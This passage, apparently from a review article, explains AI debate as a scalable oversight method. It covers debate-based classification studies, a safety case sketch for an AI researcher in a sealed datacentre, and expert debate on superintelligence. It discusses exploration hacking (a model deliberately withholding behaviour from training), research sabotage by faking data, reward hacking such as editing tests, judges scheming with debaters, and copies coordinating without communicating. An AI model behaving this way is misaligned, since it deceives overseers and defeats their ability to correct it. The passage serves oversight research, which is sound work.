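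The three roles involve slightly different tasks, though. A judge may name a winner because one side argued better and still consider the question open. A stable share of ties also does not prove that the judge made the same decision on each question. The comparison with people is more direct, and on moral, causal and linguistic questions, the more decisive judges matched the spread of human answers less well. For contested labels, a developer should therefore report how opinion divides, or at least offer "annotators would disagree" as a label, since the models rarely chose a neutral answer unless the prompt offered one.

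### What agreement with annotators measures

Accuracy in these studies means agreement with people who followed a particular set of guidelines, except where a program checks the answers. A debate can help a judge apply the guidelines, but it can't show that they are the right ones. For example, one sentence in Lee and Kim's data is a promise to create value for a sustainable future together with all stakeholders. The judge called it irrelevant because it describes no concrete action. This was an error because the guidelines count such statements as governance, but it would have been correct under different guidelines.

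The studies also omit most of the conditions that make debate a method of oversight. The judge was usually at least as capable as the debaters, and nobody trained the debaters to win. A debater assigned the wrong label argues for a falsehood, but it isn't rewarded for finding the judge's weaknesses. High agreement under these conditions shows that arguments from ordinary models can help a competent judge, but not that a weak judge could resist a model trying to mislead it.

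In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o judges with the weaker GPT-3.5 while keeping GPT-4o as the debaters. F1 fell by 6.9 points, more than when they weakened any other stage. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 as the judges instead raised F1 by three points. The system evidently relies on capable judges, which is a drawback if the goal is to supervise models more capable than the judge. But they did not report how well GPT-3.5 classifies the same claims alone, so the debate may still have helped GPT-3.5.

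Classification could nevertheless be a good test of oversight, because expert labels provide reference answers for fuzzy tasks. A suitable experiment would give a weak judge the guidelines, reward the debaters for winning, and compare the judge's verdicts with and without debate. It should also separate texts on which experts agree from contested ones, because a debater who wins on a contested text may not have misled the judge.

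### Arguments as explanations

Developers often present the written record of a debate as an explanation of the label. This is misleading when the program assigns the sides. A debater instructed to argue that a post reports a life event would produce an argument for that claim whatever the post contained. The judge's reasons are closer to an explanation, but they can be plausible and wrong. In Lee and Kim's study, the judge classified a description of a car-maintenance service as environmental because it mentioned "eco-driving" and the replacement of consumables, although the guidelines treat descriptions of a product's functions as irrelevant.

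Discussion transcripts can still contain useful detail. Mao and colleagues asked a model to rate how much risk a parent's post posed to a child. Its macro-F1 was 0.561 with the post alone, 0.571 with the experts' labels added, and 0.660 with the transcripts of the discussion. The labels show only that a post contains personal data, while the transcripts include details such as whether it gives the child's exact age or only a school year. Five independent explanations from one model worked nearly as well, at 0.653, so most of the benefit came from having written reasons rather than from the discussion itself.

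A persuasive explanation helps human readers only if the label is right. In *Beyond Detection*, Han and colleagues showed people explanations their system had generated from debates about the Snopes claims. When the system had classified a claim correctly, its explanation was about as effective at changing beliefs as a professional fact-checker's. When it was wrong, its explanation could strengthen a false belief, even if the reader also saw an accurate explanation written by a person. The system misclassified 99 of the 448 claims.

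## From accurate verdicts to a safe model

A model trained by debate could do well in every experiment and still be dangerous to use. It might have held back its best arguments during training, it might behave differently afterwards, or its few mistakes might occur where they do the most damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rule this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper offers only a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

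### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The sketch is about a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking experimental data. One copy advises the staff but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, uses the machines as it likes for about 12 hours, and returns a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. The staff then reset the datacentre. The staff may not ask questions that depend on value judgements.

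To show that the agent is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much from any other way of playing.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, *ε*′.
3. Training continues during deployment and keeps the share of errors below a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
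4. With an error rate of *ε*, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

### Whether training found the best arguments

Some of the evidence needed for the first claim exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proved that good strategies of limited size exist for prover-estimator debate, the sketch's example protocol. A training curve that levels off, as it did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, can show that the debaters have stopped improving. But they may have stopped because training stalled at a mediocre strategy, or because a model is deliberately keeping its best arguments out of training.

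Buhl and colleagues use the term exploration hacking for a model deliberately avoiding behavior that training would otherwise reinforce. It works because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. Suppose a critic knows an objection that would expose a certain kind of sabotage but raises it only once in a million critiques. In a training run with 100,000 critiques, the objection has about a 10% chance of appearing at all, so training will probably never reward it.

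The sketch therefore assumes an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to obtain a robust one. One idea is to estimate the attainable reward by taking the best of many samples from a trusted model. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. This test could mislead, because Bob may be holding back too, or he may lower Alice's reward by hacking the judge even if she was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues expect that a guarantee will require methods that examine the model's internals.

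A study from September 2026 found that debate training was slow to correct models that deliberately underperform. This result is less encouraging than the runs at Google DeepMind in which training overrode instructions to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues rely partly on starting debate training while the models are not yet misaligned enough to collude against the judge. They would stage full debates only later, to catch bad behaviour while the models are in use. This avoids the hardest case, but the developer then needs separate evidence that the model was trustworthy enough at the start.

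### From good debating to correct answers

The second claim is difficult to support because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary inquiry in which a human judge, or a model imitating one, evaluates every possible line of argument and counterargument. If every statement had ten possible replies, six rounds would produce a million lines, of which a debate follows only one. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full inquiry, and that the full inquiry is usually right.

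Obfuscated arguments would break the link between the two, because the debaters might miss a false step that the full inquiry would eventually reach. The evidence against this danger is the theorem about prover-estimator debate, but that protocol rewards correct answers only if they have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues treat questions without stable arguments as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because the protocol should return no answer to them. Evidence is missing on how many real research questions have stable arguments, and on whether obfuscation appears in trained models as predicted. Irving, a co-author of both the sketch and the protocol, said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the problem still has no good solution.

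Even the full inquiry could reach the wrong answer. A debater might switch between two meanings of a term, as in the debate about the iceberg, and prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that would expose this. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument that a debater could give. An experienced researcher can often tell that a project will fail without being able to prove it. Irving thinks people and models often guess an answer by instinct and come up with reasons afterwards. If so, a debate may test how well a model rationalises its guess, and a good guess with poor reasons would lose.

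The claim also depends on reliable human input. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit systematic ones. Experiments with human judges have found several systematic mistakes, and researchers can measure these by running debates on questions with known answers. Buhl and colleagues see no clear way to decide how much error is acceptable, or to show that people who judge mathematics well also judge research well. They suggest letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

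A model that stands in for human judges during training must also imitate their judgement faithfully, and it could scheme with the debaters. A developer might argue that the model is incapable of such deception, but this becomes harder to show as judges become more capable.

### Keeping errors rare and harmless

For the third claim, the developer keeps debating and retraining after deployment. Every answer and every action in the datacentre goes to a debate, and the model learns from the verdicts at regular intervals. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, keep only Alice's first response after training. This takes far fewer resources, but it provides no protection if the model gets unfamiliar questions or has been pretending to be aligned.

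Buhl and colleagues build on an earlier argument by Christiano about low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss grows at most in proportion to

*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*

where *ρ* is the largest loss from one decision (not the limit on sensitivity used earlier), *k* is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The table uses invented values, with *ρ* = 1, *k* = 100 and *ε*′ = 1%, and ignores constant factors:

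| Decisions | Loss before retraining catches up, *ρk*√*T* | Loss from wrong rewards, *ρε*′*T* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million |

Retraining keeps reducing the first kind of loss per decision, but it cannot reduce the second, because the model learns from the same faulty verdicts. In the long run, safety therefore depends on accurate rewards and a small *ρ*.

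The mathematics for this claim exists, but no one has demonstrated the claim in practice. Debate training experiments have so far tested models on the same kind of problem they were trained on, so the experiments provide little evidence about drift in a changing environment. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as one action when an agent works in a datacentre for hours.

For the fourth claim, the developer estimates how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in five million contains at least 30. But an agent that takes no bad actions in 99 runs and only bad actions in the hundredth also has an average error rate of 1%. Retraining the agent during a run prevents this only if the debates catch the bad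 actions.

Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others would do.

As a further check, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the staff use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false paper 20% of the time, five debates would let through one false paper in 3,125. They would also reject 23% of sound papers if each debate passed 95% of them. But if the judge always overlooks the same kind of flaw, five debates are no better than one at catching it. A paper might also mislead even if every statement in it is true.

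The evidence for the fourth claim would come from threat modelling, in which experts list the possible routes to harm and what each requires. Buhl and colleagues work through only research sabotage, not malicious code or escape from the datacentre. Their estimates could also go out of date, because continued training may make the agent capable of more harmful actions.

If a single action could cause a disaster, the third and fourth claims fail, since retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues hope that a system could one day debate many candidate actions before taking any. Even when the stakes are low, they judge their argument "not strong with current techniques". Since then, the theory behind the second claim has improved and debate training has produced its first encouraging results, but there is still no exploration guarantee.

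### Tasks without an answer key

Research is a fuzzy task, so it usually has no answer key for checking a verdict. In their August 2026 discussion of the training result, Kenton and colleagues argue that nearly all tasks, even programming, are partly fuzzy. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether other people can maintain it or whether it does what the user meant. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. Kenton and colleagues would therefore have models do the judging, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

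Mistakes in these verdicts could affect a model's behavior beyond the task at hand. A coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests its code is supposed to pass. If the judge rewards this often enough, the agent may learn more generally that the end justifies the means. Irving mentions in his interview that models trained to write insecure code went on to praise dictators, so bad habits can spread from one task to others. Kenton and colleagues consider preventing such lessons debate's main contribution to alignment, more important than training on special datasets about honesty. Their experiment supports the first part of this argument, because debate made the rewards more accurate. Whether more accurate rewards also make a model more trustworthy in other situations is untested.

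Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject because the judge can do the algebra to check a critic's claim that an equation has only one solution. No such calculation can show whether a research plan is unoriginal, so a critic's confident tone may sway the judge more. The word limit that restrained critics in the mathematics experiment could also hinder them more when they have to explain a subtle weakness in a long piece of research.

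For fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training a small model on the verdicts of a small judge, then having a much stronger judge that played no part in training mark the results. This could reveal whether the small model had learned to fool its own judge. The test would miss tricks that work on both judges, and developers could not use it for their most capable models, because no stronger judge exists for them.

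Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge for auditing research.

### Systems far beyond human level

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligent AI. In the *Transcript* published by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that superalignment, or aligning superintelligent systems, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

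Yudkowsky's claim is about who could solve the problem, and it could be true even if a solution exists. A proof that some form of debate works would therefore not be enough to refute it. Someone would also have to find the proof in time, show that it applies to real models, and persuade companies to use the method.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says he wants models to supervise themselves as they grow stronger. He says today's methods might be good enough if a perfectly aligned superintelligence could go back in time and supervise its own training, but in reality the supervision has to come from earlier and weaker models. He hopes that, under the right training rules, a model that starts close enough to good behaviour will keep correcting itself towards it. Small reward hacks would lead to larger ones if the rules were wrong.

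Irving co-founded Resolution, a research organisation, to find the right rules. Its plans include describing a superintelligent model mathematically and proving which oversight protocols work for it. They also include designing small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle, such as obfuscated arguments. AI companies could use the results to decide which of the many possible training methods to try at full scale. Irving expects AI to speed up the theoretical work because proofs are easy to verify, although a proof checker can't verify that the debaters in a theorem resemble real models.

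Irving accepts much of the case for pessimism. He expects a sudden change once models become too capable for people to check their work, and all present evidence comes from before that point. Today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, whereas people can exchange arguments for hours, so he doubts that current experiments show how superintelligent debaters would behave. He compares a fixed source of reward to a weak opponent at Go. A program trained only against that opponent learns moves that beat it but loses badly to a strong player. He says no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale.

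The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether research can close this gap in time. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three years. The methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and companies racing one another would find it hard to adopt them. He therefore wants AI development to slow down now. His optimism depends partly on companies and governments changing their behavior, which is close to what Yudkowsky doubts will happen.

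Christiano, another author of the 2018 proposal, also expects current methods to reach a limit. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

Pursuing several approaches improves the odds only if they fail for different reasons. Five independent approaches with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance that at least one works. But Irving expects obfuscated arguments to threaten every form of scalable oversight, so trying several versions of debate would improve the odds little more than trying one. Resolution's programme also includes work on models' personalities and on how they learn, which may not share this weakness. Developers would still have to recognise which approach had worked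 before relying on it.

Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves. Buhl and colleagues likewise see alignment research as a promising use for their agent in the datacentre. Either plan requires people to trust alignment research that they may be unable to check, so some method of oversight has to work on fuzzy tasks before AI can help find a better one.
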